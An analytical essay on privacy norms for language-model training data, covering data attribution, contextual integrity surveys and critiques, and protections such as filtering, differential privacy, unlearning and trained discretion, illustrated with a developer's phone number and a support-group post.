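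The computation is slow because there are so many documents. If computing one gradient took a tenth of a second, a single processor would need about ten years for OLMo's 3.2 billion documents. Liu and colleagues call influence functions intractable at this scale. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method that avoids computing a gradient for each document. The method adjusts one copy of the model towards the answer and another away from it, then ranks documents by how much their loss differs between the two. It still has to run both copies on every document it ranks.

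Tracing a phone number can take less computation. A lab could search the training data for the number, which might turn up a few hundred documents, and estimate the influence of only those. But the estimates may not be accurate.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by fine-tuning a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. They then asked about a fact and measured recall, the share of the right documents that a method ranked at the top. When a single document stated each fact, the attribution method TRAK had a recall of about 0.9. With 50 documents per fact, its recall fell below 0.1. The recall of EK-FAC, a stronger method, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Keyword search did well throughout because the facts contained distinctive names.

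Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the usual loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, the usual gradient contains a factor of 1 − p, which is only 0.001 when p is 0.999. The model gives each token of a memorised phone number a high probability, so those tokens hardly count towards the document's score. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and scored each document using only its most influential tokens. On average, this raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

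These are large gains, but the tests used one-token answers and models fine-tuned on small synthetic datasets. They measured whether a method finds all the documents that state a fact, which is easier than deciding how much each one contributed. Even at this small scale, the main experiments took about 2,400 hours of processor time.

### One phone number on three pages

Suppose the developer also works as a consultant and uses one phone number for everything. The number appears in three training documents, and a model gives it to a stranger.

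| Source | How the number got there | Who was meant to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Business page | The developer posted it to attract clients | Anyone who might want to hire a consultant |
| Leaked customer list | The developer gave it to a shop for deliveries, and a thief published the shop's records | The shop and its couriers |
| Post in a divorce support forum | The developer, using a pseudonym, offered to talk to another member | Members of the forum |

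A text match finds the number in all three documents but doesn't show which one the model learned it from. OLMoTrace could also mislead an investigator. If the answer has the words "call me on" before the number and only the forum post has the same wording, the longest match is the whole phrase, so the system may show the forum post and leave out the other two documents. An investigator can avoid this by searching for the number alone.

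Retraining might not settle the matter either. Suppose a model trained on all three documents gives the number with a probability of 0.90, and a model trained on any two gives it with a probability of 0.88. Removing any one document lowers the probability by only 0.02, so each seems to matter little, yet removing all three would bring it close to zero. The number then has no single source whose norms could govern the answer.

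If the strictest norms of any source applied, a thief could make every chatbot withhold a firm's phone number just by including the number in a leak. If the most permissive norms applied instead, because the number is on a business page anyway, a chatbot could tell a stranger that it belongs to a particular member of the divorce forum.

Both responses treat the digits as the information that flows, but an answer also connects them with a person in some role. If a potential client asks how to reach the consultancy, the answer conveys a business contact, and the norms of the business page allow it whichever document the model learned from. If somebody asks who is behind the pseudonym, the answer depends on the forum post, whose norms forbid it. The business page doesn't make this answer acceptable, because it doesn't mention the forum.

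This suggests a workable rule. An answer is acceptable if, for each thing it conveys, at least one source's norms would allow this recipient to have it on these terms. The operator has to apply the rule to the whole answer as well as its parts, because two harmless facts can reveal a third when combined. A request for the developer's phone number with no stated reason remains difficult. The chatbot could give it as the consultancy's number, which the business page supports, but not as a private number for any purpose.

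Someone might object that a business page can't excuse the answer if the model learned the number only from the leak. A receptionist who looks up a client's number in a stolen file, when it is also in the phone book, is wrong to use the file, though the caller receives nothing improper. Similarly, the shop's customers can complain that the lab collected the leaked list and trained on it, even if a particular answer is harmless.

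Under this rule, the lab needs to know where the number appears and on what terms more than it needs to know which document had the most influence. The lab itself, at least, can find where the number appears by searching, but to know the terms it needs a kind of record that labs seldom keep. That record should also include dates, because if the developer closes the consultancy and takes down the business page, the model will go on giving out the number after the only source that justified doing so has gone.

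## Who settles the norm, and when may a new flow override it?

A lab with perfect records of where the developer's phone number came from would still need to know what maintainers regard as a proper use of it. Some project pages include this information, for example in a note that the number is only for security problems. Most don't, so the norm exists only in what the people involved expect of each other. Researchers usually study such expectations with surveys.

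### Surveys of imagined flows

In a factorial vignette survey, people rate short scenarios that a computer assembles at random from a list of parts. In one scenario a bank might learn someone's marital status from a government website, and in the next an employer might learn it from a data broker. Because the parts vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one changes the ratings.

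Martin and Nissenbaum (2016), in *Measuring Privacy*, asked 569 people how well scenarios that varied in who received information and how they used it met their privacy expectations. They compared the results with two older measures of opinion. One asks people how sensitive a type of information is. The other, by Alan Westin, sorts the public into privacy "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" and the "unconcerned". Ratings of sensitive information depended heavily on the recipient and the use, while Westin's categories made relatively little difference. Even the unconcerned rated the scenarios, on average, as failing to meet their expectations. People in all three categories largely agreed on what counts as a violation, as we would expect if they share a norm.

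Martin and Nissenbaum's *Privacy of Public Data* applies the method to facts that governments keep in public records, such as voter registration, marital status, criminal standing and property ownership. The scenarios varied the subject, the recipient (such as a bank, an employer or a friend) and the source (the person concerned, the government or a data broker). These factors affected people's judgments, which is direct evidence that people still care who receives information once it is public.

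Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) come closer to the subject of training data in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. They surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, each of whom rated 30 scenarios in which an organisation received their ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios varied in seven ways: the recipient, its location, its purpose, which conversations it received, whether anyone had told the user or asked for consent, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether software had removed personal details. On scales from 0 to 100, the average ratings were 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern.

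The table shows how some changes to a scenario affected the ratings, in points.

| Change to the scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody told the user about the collection, instead of asking for consent | −4.15 | +2.42 |
| Somebody told the user, instead of asking for consent | −0.37 | +0.23 |
| Personal details stayed in, instead of coming out | −2.03 | +2.33 |
| The conversations were not anonymous | −1.36 | +1.12 |
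| A big technology company received them, instead of a hospital | +1.28 | +0.18 |
| The purpose was training future AI models, instead of improving users' experience | −0.38 | +0.54 |

The effects in the first and third rows are statistically significant for both ratings, while the effect of anonymity is significant only for appropriateness. The published p-value for anonymity, below 0.001, doesn't match its t-value, which implies about 0.02. The other changes in the table had no detectable effect. Even the largest effect is small relative to the standard deviation of the appropriateness ratings, which was 31 points.

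Tran and colleagues conclude that informed consent matters to users. But respondents rated being told about the collection almost as highly as being asked, so the figures are better evidence that users value notice. The scenarios also leave out whether the user agreed when asked.

It is surprising that the recipient made no difference, since Nissenbaum's theory implies that it should, and she and Martin found in their surveys that it did. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to sharing chatbot data whoever receives it. The survey's design could also explain the result. Its seven factors allow 10,080 combinations, including a hospital that uses conversations about someone's job to fight terrorism. The researchers estimated each recipient's average effect across all purposes and did not test whether the effect depended on the purpose. But contextual integrity implies that a hospital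 is a good recipient for some purposes and a bad one for others, and an average can hide this.

None of the scenarios involved a model repeating a detail to a stranger. The survey therefore provides some evidence on whether users accept training, but almost none on what they think about regeneration.

### Why a preference or a statute is not yet a norm

A survey measures what people approve of, but a norm can bind people who dislike it. Most taxpayers would probably prefer not to report their earnings, but they still have to. Martin and Nissenbaum accept this distinction, calling popular opinion "but one determinant of legitimate privacy expectations" in their work on public records. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis quotes the passage in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025).

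Behaviour isn't a better guide. In Tran and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents considered chatbot conversations sensitive, yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and about a quarter had used it for mental health support. Sceptics call this kind of mismatch the privacy paradox and conclude that people don't care much about privacy. Martin and Nissenbaum reply that people adjust their behaviour to details that general survey questions leave out. *Breaking the Privacy Paradox* adds that what consumers do in a market may not show whether they approve of a firm's conduct. Someone who tells a chatbot about their depression wants help, and may still expect the company to keep the conversation private.

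The choice of respondents matters too. A norm of software development depends on what maintainers, contributors and users expect of one another, and a random sample of the public would include few of these people. A sample of chatbot users would be worse for studying the norms of a patients' forum, because it would mostly represent people who might receive the members' stories.

Statutes are useful evidence of a norm because legislators have had to state who may tell what to whom. But they often cover only part of a context. US health privacy law, for example, binds clinics and insurers but not the members of a patients' forum, who may have a strict understanding that nobody repeats what they read. A law can also be out of date or reflect the interests of whoever lobbied for it. The law cannot itself be the norm, because people can criticise it for permitting a flow that those in the context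 rightly consider a betrayal.

Norms also differ between countries. According to PrivaCI's record of its 2025 symposium, Frederic Gerdon surveyed 1,682 people in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom about using personal data for the public benefit. German respondents were markedly reluctant to share data under some transmission principles, and British respondents wanted more individual control. A chatbot that serves all three countries has to follow some set of norms, and an average of the three may not match any one country's.

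### Working out a norm by deliberation

Deliberation is an alternative to inferring norms from ratings. An organiser brings together people in the relevant roles, explains the flow, and lets them question experts and one another before they propose terms for it. For project pages, the group might include maintainers, people who report security flaws, and engineers from a lab. It might agree that a chatbot can pass on a project's contact address to anyone who has business with the project, but should never volunteer a home address. The organiser would also record who disagreed and why.

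Unlike survey respondents, panel participants can ask for missing information. At the symposium, Alisa Frik and colleagues presented a draft vignette survey about chatbots, and the audience debated how to describe the sender without reaching an answer. Naming the product might not be enough if respondents don't know what role it plays in society. A panel could discuss this question, whereas each survey respondent would settle it privately in their own way.

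There is little evidence so far on how well deliberation would work for training data. In another symposium project, Marco Houben and colleagues held workshops about a system that predicts which pupils will drop out of school. Asked how the researchers would recognise a participant breaking a norm, the presenter said that the workshops let people express their own views and may not be suited to identifying violations. A panel can also reproduce the power relations of the community it represents. Kyle Beadle and colleagues found that members of LGBTQ+ communities on Reddit sometimes took other members' posts out of context to silence dissent. There may be no single view of what "the community" expects, and the members whom exposure would harm most may be the least willing to join a panel.

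In practice, the company that runs a chatbot often decides. Mireshghallah, in *From Black and White to Gray*, complains that almost all companies want a privacy expert to write fixed rules and then train a model to follow them. She would rather have models weigh the long-term outcomes for everyone a disclosure affects, and she doubts that most cases have a single correct answer. Her criticism of uniform rules is persuasive, but the company would still be choosing which outcomes matter. As a reasonable compromise, panels could set defaults for kinds of source, such as software documentation or patients' forums, and operators would apply them and explain any departures. This would need perhaps a few dozen panels, instead of one for every website.

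### The developer's contact details

Once somebody has identified a norm, the CI heuristic can test a flow that departs from it by comparing the new flow with the established one. Suppose maintainers expect people to use their contact details for project business. The heuristic would then compare a chatbot reciting those details from memory with people reading them on the project page.

In the first layer, an analyst considers who gains and who loses. Someone reporting a security flaw saves a few minutes, and everyone who runs the software benefits if the report arrives sooner. The operator has a more useful product to sell. The developer wants the report, but also gets sales calls and misdirected complaints. If the chatbot gives a harasser the developer's home address, the developer and anyone else who lives there could be in danger.

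The second layer concerns ethical and political values. Access to information and fairness to people who are bad at searching the web count in favour of answering. The developer's safety and autonomy count against answering some requests, because the developer chose to be reachable as a maintainer, not as a private person. It also seems unfair for a company to profit from a product while an unpaid volunteer handles the calls.

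The third layer concerns the purpose of software development, which is to make working software. This depends on strangers being able to report faults. If maintainers come to expect calls from anyone who asks a chatbot, some will remove their phone numbers, and urgent reports will take longer to reach them. The purpose therefore supports giving contact details to someone with a fault to report, but counts against giving them to everyone.

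Giving the project's email address to a bug reporter fits the norm, so that case hardly needs the heuristic. Giving out the home address fails in all three layers unless the person asking has an unusual need for it. The recruiter who wants the phone number is a less clear case, because some developers would welcome a job offer. But Nissenbaum's presumption favours the established norm, and the recruiter can do without the chatbot. A link to the project page would serve just as well and remain useful if the number changes, so reciting details from memory adds little that could justify overriding the norm.

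### A post about a mental health crisis

Suppose a teacher in a small town joins an online support group and writes about a week she spent in hospital after a mental health crisis. She says her husband doesn't know the full story, and describes what helped her in the first days at home. Anyone can read the forum without an account, but she is writing to people who have been through something similar and who reply with their own experiences. The transmission principle combines confidence with reciprocity, but a stranger who learns her story from a chatbot neither offers her confidentiality nor shares anything in return.

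The teacher could lose her job or damage her marriage if a model repeats the post to the wrong person. Her husband also has interests at stake, although he wrote nothing. Other people in a crisis would gain from her practical advice, and so would an operator whose chatbot gives better answers. Her headteacher might claim an interest in knowing about staff health, much as employers claim an interest in medical records in Nissenbaum's example.

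Her autonomy includes deciding whom to tell about her illness, and fairness requires that an old diagnosis not determine whether she keeps her job. But fairness is also a reason to share what the group has learned, since many people with the same illness can't afford a therapist. These values conflict only if helping those people requires identifying her, which it usually doesn't.

The group exists for mutual support, which depends on members being frank. If they expect a model to quote them, they may leave out the details that make their advice useful, move to a closed group, or stop posting. People who only read the forum would then lose help too. This could happen even if the model almost never quoted anyone, because members would act on what they expect and can't check how often it happens. Nissenbaum makes the same argument about patients who lie to their doctors for fear of exposure.

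Tran and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that members would behave this way. Their respondents tended to disagree that their chats would stay private, with an average agreement of 40 out of 100, but many still discussed their health. People may keep disclosing things when they need help and have nowhere better to go. But support groups could be more fragile, because they also rely on members who have recovered, post mainly to help others, and would lose little by stopping.

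The answer also depends on how much detail the model gives. Mireshghallah contrasts saying that someone has "a health condition" with saying that they have anxiety, or that they take 20 milligrams of a named drug every day. In a small town, "a primary school teacher who was in hospital last spring" may identify the teacher without her name. An exact quotation can also identify someone if it is pasted into a search engine.

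The table shows how the verdict changes with the person asking and the request.

| Source | Request | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project page | A user asks how to report a security flaw | Give the project's contact address | The developer posted it for this purpose |
| Project page | A recruiter asks for maintainers' phone numbers | Link to the project pages instead | The calls cost volunteers time and do little for the software |
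| Project page | Someone with a grudge asks where the developer lives | Refuse | The developer's safety |
| Support group | The headteacher asks if the teacher has been ill | Refuse | Exposure harms her and discourages others from posting |
| Support group | A person in a crisis asks what helps in the first days at home | Give general advice without quoting her | It serves the group's purpose and reveals nothing about her |
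| Support group | A journalist asks for a moving quotation from a member | Refuse | The journalist can ask the group for a volunteer |
| Support group | A researcher asks what members say about a drug's side effects | Disputed | Pooled answers may help patients, but the members agreed to help each other, not to take part in research |

The group's purpose can sometimes override a member's wishes. If the teacher wrote tonight that she was about to harm herself, a moderator might be right to call the emergency services without asking her. That exception doesn't give a model a reason to reveal the old post, because the post doesn't show whether she is in danger now.

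### Would two analysts reach the same verdict?

Critics doubt that the heuristic gives definite answers. Diamantis quotes Michael Birnhack, who writes that many of its stages call for judgements that depend on "the eyes of the beholder", and the sociologist James Rule, who thinks it unreasonable to expect conscientious analysts to agree even when they have the same facts. Diamantis adds that Nissenbaum lists values such as freedom, democracy, security and efficiency without ranking them or saying whether they matter more or less than the purposes of the context. For example, in the case of the researcher in the table, an analyst who puts patients' welfare first would answer the question, but one who puts the members' understanding first would refuse.

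Nissenbaum's presumption in favour of established norms partly answers this objection. An analyst who cannot decide between the old flow and the new one should keep the old one, so in the researcher's case the chatbot should wait until the group has agreed. Rival theories need judgement too. Diamantis accepts that "consensual" and "public" are ambiguous, but argues that each additional contested value gives people more to disagree about. This doesn't always follow, because several considerations can point the same way, as they do when the headteacher asks about the teacher. But the objection remains, because contextual integrity has no method for weighing the layers when they conflict and the case for change is strong.

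Diamantis thinks the choice of context is just as uncertain. Nissenbaum has compared using a search engine to doing research in a library, where borrowing records are confidential. But Google might prefer to describe its users as customers, and advertisers might describe them in another way. Diamantis also points out that he had to show his driving licence to get a library card. Even if a judge accepts the library comparison, then, Google could demand identification before every search.

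The library example is less damaging than it seems, because a library asks for identification mainly to get its books back, and a search engine lends nothing. An analyst who asks what each norm is for can therefore apply the library's confidentiality of reading to search engines without the identity check. The dispute over how to describe the context is harder to resolve. A company that sells a look-up service will say that the output context is commerce, while the developer will say that it is still software development. Establishing the norms of the source context first helps, because they don't depend on how the company describes its product.

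### When a technology has no precedent

In *Why You Should Not Use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology* (2025), Alexandra Prégent raises the concern, according to Diamantis, that an ill-intentioned evaluator could exploit the theory's indeterminacy to manipulate the result. New technology gives such a person more room because, on Diamantis's account, an analyst has to find an older context that resembles the new one. For a general-purpose chatbot there are several candidates, including a library, a search engine and a confidant.

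Nissenbaum addressed part of this problem in 2019. She wrote that audiences had shown her countless practices with no reasonable precursor, and concluded that an evaluation doesn't have to begin with one. An analyst can describe the flow with the five parameters and go straight to interests, values and contextual purposes. This makes the theory usable for new technology, but without an older practice for comparison, the analyst has no established norm to presume in favour of. The best reply to Birnhack and Rule is therefore unavailable in the cases where people are most likely to disagree.

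Prégent's objection is weaker against regeneration than against many other uses of AI. A language model may be unprecedented, but the developer's page and the support group had norms before anyone trained a model on them. The analyst can ask whether the new flow respects those norms without first deciding what kind of thing a chatbot is. The objection is stronger against flows with no such source context, such as those that begin in the chat itself.

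Another critic whom Diamantis quotes, Ibo van de Poel, worries about technology that reinforces injustice without violating any established norm, in which case applying the theory would reveal no problem. For example, if landlords had always been free to ask about an applicant's past, a chatbot that gave them the answers instantly might seem to continue the same practice. Comparing all five parameters would show some differences, such as a new sender, but not that the old practice was unfair.

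### People who had no say in the norm

Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte argue that an analysis based on norms can miss the privacy needs of vulnerable people, because these people have no say in what others agree is appropriate. Survey averages can also obscure such needs. Diamantis reports that in Martin and Nissenbaum's work on public records, women objected more than men to the use of marital status in job applications. An average over all respondents would understate the objection of the group more likely to be harmed by the practice.

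Nissenbaum chose "appropriate" as her standard, instead of "correct" or "excellent", because she sees established norms as compromises. She relies on the heuristic to identify those that merely suit the powerful, which it can do because its first layer covers everyone a flow affects. But nobody applies the heuristic to a flow that conforms to a bad norm unless somebody questions the norm itself, and the people the flow harms may be in a poor position to do so.

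At the 2025 symposium, Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Kirsten Martin proposed a moral minimum to deal with this. They draw on the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which focuses on what people are actually able to do and be. Their list has ten core capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and affiliation (relations with others). A flow is unjust if it pushes anyone below the minimum for any of these, even if it improves another capability. Telling the headteacher about the crisis might get the teacher medical support, but this wouldn't excuse the disclosure if she lost her place among her colleagues as a result.

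Gianclaudio Malgieri similarly suggested at the symposium that the greater the imbalance of power, the less it should take to treat someone as vulnerable. Both proposals would protect the teacher better than a survey of chatbot users could. They also introduce standards from outside the context, and somebody has to set the minimum. McDonald and Forte's objection therefore applies to the theory in its original form, and a moral minimum answers it only if vulnerable people help to set that minimum.

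### What would happen in court?

Diamantis argues that contextual integrity would harm privacy if judges adopted it as a legal rule, even if they were neutral and tried hard to apply it. Complicated standards favour whoever can pay for the best lawyers and experts. Companies also design the platforms, so they help create the social contexts that judges must interpret. Judges will look for written evidence of what both sides expected, and may find little besides the company's privacy policy.

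He also thinks judges' mistakes would add up in the companies' favour. Suppose one court wrongly stops a lab from training on support-group posts, and another wrongly allows it. A lab that loses can change its practice slightly and try again, which forces somebody to bring a new case, but group members who lose can't change the violation to get a second hearing. Over time, people also get used to the practice. Earlier decisions would do little to correct this, because a ruling about one context gives little guidance about another.

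Diamantis says that contextual integrity may still be the best theory available. He suggests three changes: describing contexts from one party's point of view, such as the data subject's; ranking the values; and banning some practices outright, possibly including facial recognition in public places. He wonders whether the result would still be contextual integrity. Outright bans seem compatible with it, since a legislature can conclude that a flow fails in every context it has considered. Panels that set defaults for different kinds of sources would also help, because a judge could apply the default without reconstructing a social context from competing expert testimony. But companies would have the money to influence the panels too.

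The hardest objection to answer is that companies can change norms gradually. If they move in small steps, people adjust to each one, and the new practice becomes the established norm that the theory presumes to be right. Nissenbaum admits in her 2010 book that the framework appears to offer "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice", but she hopes that social contexts will be robust enough to resist. Diamantis replies that even entrenched norms change, and that a patient company can wait for them to do so.

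For training data, a lab could partly guard against this by judging each document by the norms that applied when its author shared it. This rule would still protect the teacher who posted when members expected only other members to read their stories, even if later members stopped expecting that. It would not protect people who join once everyone expects models to quote them. Any argument that they are entitled to something better would have to appeal to the group's purpose instead of their expectations.

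## Can filtering, private training or refusal keep the original norms?

Even if a panel of maintainers decides what a chatbot may do with their contact details, the lab still has to make its model behave that way. The table lists the main methods and which parameters of a flow each can account for.

| Protection | What it does | Parameters it can take into account |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Deletes personal details from the training text | Information type |
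| Deduplication | Keeps one copy of repeated text | None |
| Differential privacy | Limits the effect of any one record on the model | Sender and recipient, if they determine what counts as one record |
| Unlearning | Removes the effect of chosen text after training | Subject, information type, and the withdrawal of consent |
| Trained judgement | Teaches the model when to withhold a detail | All five, as far as the model can tell what they are |
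| Access rules | Let the model read only what a particular user may see | All five, if somebody has recorded them |

### Deleting details before training

Filtering, or sanitisation, usually relies on fixed patterns, such as ten digits laid out like a US phone number, because running a language model over every page of a large corpus would be too slow. Subramani and colleagues improved the usual patterns and added rules, such as one rejecting numbers with a non-existent area code. Their filter flagged about 1.28 million strings in the Pile as phone numbers without a country code, but after checking a sample by hand, they estimated that only 278,000 were genuine. One false alarm was 2147483647, a common programming constant that begins with a Dallas area code. The filter did better on email addresses, where about 12.6 million of 16.4 million were genuine. The researchers did not measure how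 many genuine details it missed.

Like a PII test, such a filter checks only the type of information. Even a perfect one would delete the developer's contact address for bug reports along with the home address. It would also miss private facts that have no fixed format, such as Alice's divorce in Brown and colleagues' example.

Even if the lab deletes everything Alice wrote, Bob's messages to Alice and Charlie still reveal her divorce. A list of words to filter can't express the norm, which concerns who may tell whom. A filter for the word "divorce" might catch what Bob tells Charlie but miss his question to Alice about custody of her children, or somebody's later remark that Alice is single. It would also delete a lawyer's public guide to divorce.

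Deduplication is more effective against word-for-word memorisation. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four small models on data that contained 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between 1 and 50 times. They then prompted the models with the text before each detail. Of the frequencies tested, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B first reproduced at least half of the details at 10 appearances, and Gemma 3 1B at 50.

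Removing repeats should therefore help, but a deduplication program would not detect that Bob's two messages concern the same divorce. Repetition is also a poor guide to privacy, because a company's credit card number may appear in hundreds of staff emails, as Brown and colleagues point out, and still be private to the company.

### Removing one person's details can expose another's

Removing some people's personal details can also expose people whose details stay in the data. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the result. They prompted the model with 25,000 snippets of web text and noted which addresses it produced. Then they deleted those addresses from the data and fine-tuned the original GPT-2 again.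 The new model produced addresses that the previous one had not. The same prompts stopped producing new addresses only after four rounds of deletion.

Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed others. To rule out chance, Borkar and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning five times without deleting anything, and these models revealed fewer distinct addresses than the models trained after a deletion. The newly exposed addresses were mostly ones that the original model could already predict easily. Borkar and colleagues suspect that it had nearly memorised them.

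Adding addresses had a larger effect. A model fine-tuned on half of the addresses revealed 57 of them, and one fine-tuned on all of them revealed 283. For one group of addresses that stayed in the data throughout, the number extracted rose about 7.5 times as others were added. So a filter that removes most personal details probably protects people on the whole, including some whose details it misses. But a lab that deletes one person's details on request cannot assume that everyone else is as safe as before. It would have to repeat its leakage tests for the people whose details remain, and they may not know that anything has changed.

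### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change the result of training. Because training involves random steps, the same data can lead to different models. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible models. A training method A is ε-differentially private if, for every such choice:

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

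If ε (epsilon) is zero, the record makes no difference, and larger values give weaker protection. Most practical versions add a tiny number, δ, to the right-hand side, which allows a small chance of exceeding the limit. The limit also applies to whatever the model later writes, because the record can affect that text only through the model.

The standard method of private training, DP-SGD, changes each training step. The program computes a separate gradient for every record in the batch and shrinks any gradient above a fixed size, a step called clipping. It then averages the gradients and adds random noise before adjusting the weights. Clipping limits how much one record can change the weights, and the noise hides most of the remaining effect.

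If a secret appears in k records, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). Suppose a model trained without the relevant records would have a one in ten billion chance of stating the developer's phone number and a 1% chance of guessing that Alice is getting divorced. The table shows the highest probabilities that the definition allows once the records are in the data, with ε = 1 and ignoring δ.

| Records with the secret | Factor | Phone number | Divorce |
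|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in 10 billion | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 20 in 10 billion | 20% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 2.2 in a million | No limit |

With ten records, the phone number is still quite safe because it was already very hard to guess. The divorce has no guaranteed protection, because 22,000 times 1% is more than 100%. Many of the secrets people care about most, such as an illness or a pregnancy, are also easy to guess.

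The bound describes the worst case, and real leakage is usually lower. When Noor and colleagues trained their four models with ε = 5, none reproduced any of the details, even those that appeared 50 times. The factor for 50 records is e^250, or about 10^108, so the guarantee offered no useful protection for those details. With clipping but no noise, three of the four models still reproduced at least half of the details that appeared 50 times. The result for full DP-SGD is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks that Noor and colleagues tried, and the main reason to choose differential privacy over less demanding methods is that it is supposed to hold against attacks nobody has tried.

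### What counts as one record?

The definition doesn't specify what counts as a record. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, compare several answers for a collection of emails. In one email, Alice tells Bob she hopes he is recovering well from surgery.

If each email is a record, the guarantee covers the text of one email, but Bob's surgery may come up in many. If a record is everything that one person sent, it covers all of Bob's emails but not Alice's. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues therefore assign each email to its sender and all its recipients, and protect everything that any one person sent or received. Their program first selects a set of emails in which nobody appears more than a fixed number of times. Finding the largest such set is computationally hard when every email belongs to several people, so the program uses a reasonably good one. The selection also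 tends to favour emails with few recipients.

This method needs the sender and recipients of every message, two of Nissenbaum's parameters. An email archive has them, but a typical web corpus does not. Even protecting a single author's text takes extra work. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes a method that often performs better than just limiting each user's examples, but it requires engineers to carry user identities through the whole training process, and the well-known libraries did not support it. In practice, the protected record is therefore often just a piece of text. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), for example, warns that its guarantee protects one prompt and not a person who contributes several.

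None of these definitions protects Alice when Bob tells Charlie about her divorce, because she neither sent nor received the message. Brown and colleagues would ideally define a record as a secret, so that the guarantee covered every message that reveals the divorce. But somebody would then have to find all those messages, which filtering could not do and differential privacy was meant to make unnecessary.

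### The cost of private training

In *VaultGemma* (2025), Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues at Google describe a model with 1 billion weights that they trained with differential privacy from the start. It was then the largest such model with public weights, and Noor and colleagues still used it as their example of private pretraining in November 2026. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which can contain several short documents or part of a long one. The training mixture included some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. If a detail appears in seven sequences, the limit on how much it can change the probability of an output is a factor of e^14, or about 1.2 million.

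The measured protection was again much better than this. Google's researchers gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, and it never reproduced the text that followed, even approximately. Every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised some passages. But VaultGemma scored only 11% on a set of trivia questions, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. Its developers judged it about as useful overall as non-private models from five years earlier.

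It also makes more factual mistakes. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and compared each claim with the real article. On science topics, the real articles supported an average of 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3 1B's. In another experiment, they trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. With ε at 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data.

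These losses occur because a model trained with differential privacy has difficulty learning anything that appears in only a few records, whether it is secret or not. A project's address for security reports may appear on a single page and be meant for everyone, while a rumour about a private person may appear on thousands of pages. Differential privacy makes the address harder to learn than the rumour, which is the reverse of what the norms require. A model that hasn't learned the developer's number may make one up.

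### Letting the context set ε

Choosing ε means trading privacy against accuracy, and the mathematics does not determine the right balance. Early theoretical work suggested values such as 0.1 or 0.01, while practitioners have tended to use 1 to 8. In *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Sebastian Benthall and Rachel Cummings propose that the social context should guide the choice. In their version of contextual integrity, a norm can require a particular kind and amount of noise.

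Suppose a hospital gives researchers statistics on its patients. An analyst would ask how accurate the figures must be to help cure disease, and how much each patient could lose if identified. The norm could then allow the flow only if ε is below some value. It could also specify who adds the noise. In one version of differential privacy, a trusted organisation collects the true data and adds noise to the results. In another, each person adds noise before sending their data, so the organisation never receives the true data. The published figures might look similar, but the two versions send patients' information to different recipients.

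Benthall and Cummings acknowledge that society has not yet formed clear expectations about differential privacy, partly because many people do not understand how it works. A survey could hardly discover the public's norm for ε, but a panel that had time to learn about differential privacy might do better.

The proposal suits a census or a medical study better than a chatbot trained on the web. A training run normally has a single ε, but a patients' forum might need a much lower value than software documentation. The developer's number also gets the same protection whether the bug reporter or the harasser asks for it, because the program adds the noise during training.

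### What unlearning removes

Unlearning is meant to remove the effect of particular text after training. Deleting the text and retraining from scratch does this with certainty, but for a large model it takes as much computing as the original training, and Borkar and colleagues found that it can expose other people. Approximate methods take less computing. They adjust the finished model to make it less likely to produce the unwanted text, but in later tests researchers have often recovered some of that text by rewording the question or training the model a little further on related material.

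Borkar and colleagues similarly found that, during ordinary training, some addresses a model had stopped producing came back after it trained on text with overlapping names. They did not test approximate unlearning, but their finding shows that a model may still have memorised a detail it no longer states in response to one set of prompts.

Unlearning fits a norm best when the terms of the original sharing have changed for everyone, such as when a person withdraws consent or the developer closes a consultancy and gives up its phone number. It fits less well when only some recipients should lose access, because successful unlearning removes the detail for all of them. It also depends on somebody asking, and Alice would have to tell the lab about her divorce so that it could find the messages that mention it.

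### Teaching a model to keep a secret

Brown and colleagues observe that people usually protect secrets through discretion, not by forgetting them. A model with discretion could use the developer's number to help one person and withhold it from another. None of the methods applied before or during training can make this distinction.

Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, examined whether models already represent the relevant norms. They gave four open models pairs of short descriptions, such as a doctor discussing a patient's depression with a specialist or with friends at a dinner party. They then trained a simple classifier on the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text, to tell acceptable flows from unacceptable ones. It separated the two almost perfectly. On examples from ConfAIde, which it had not trained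 on, it scored up to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

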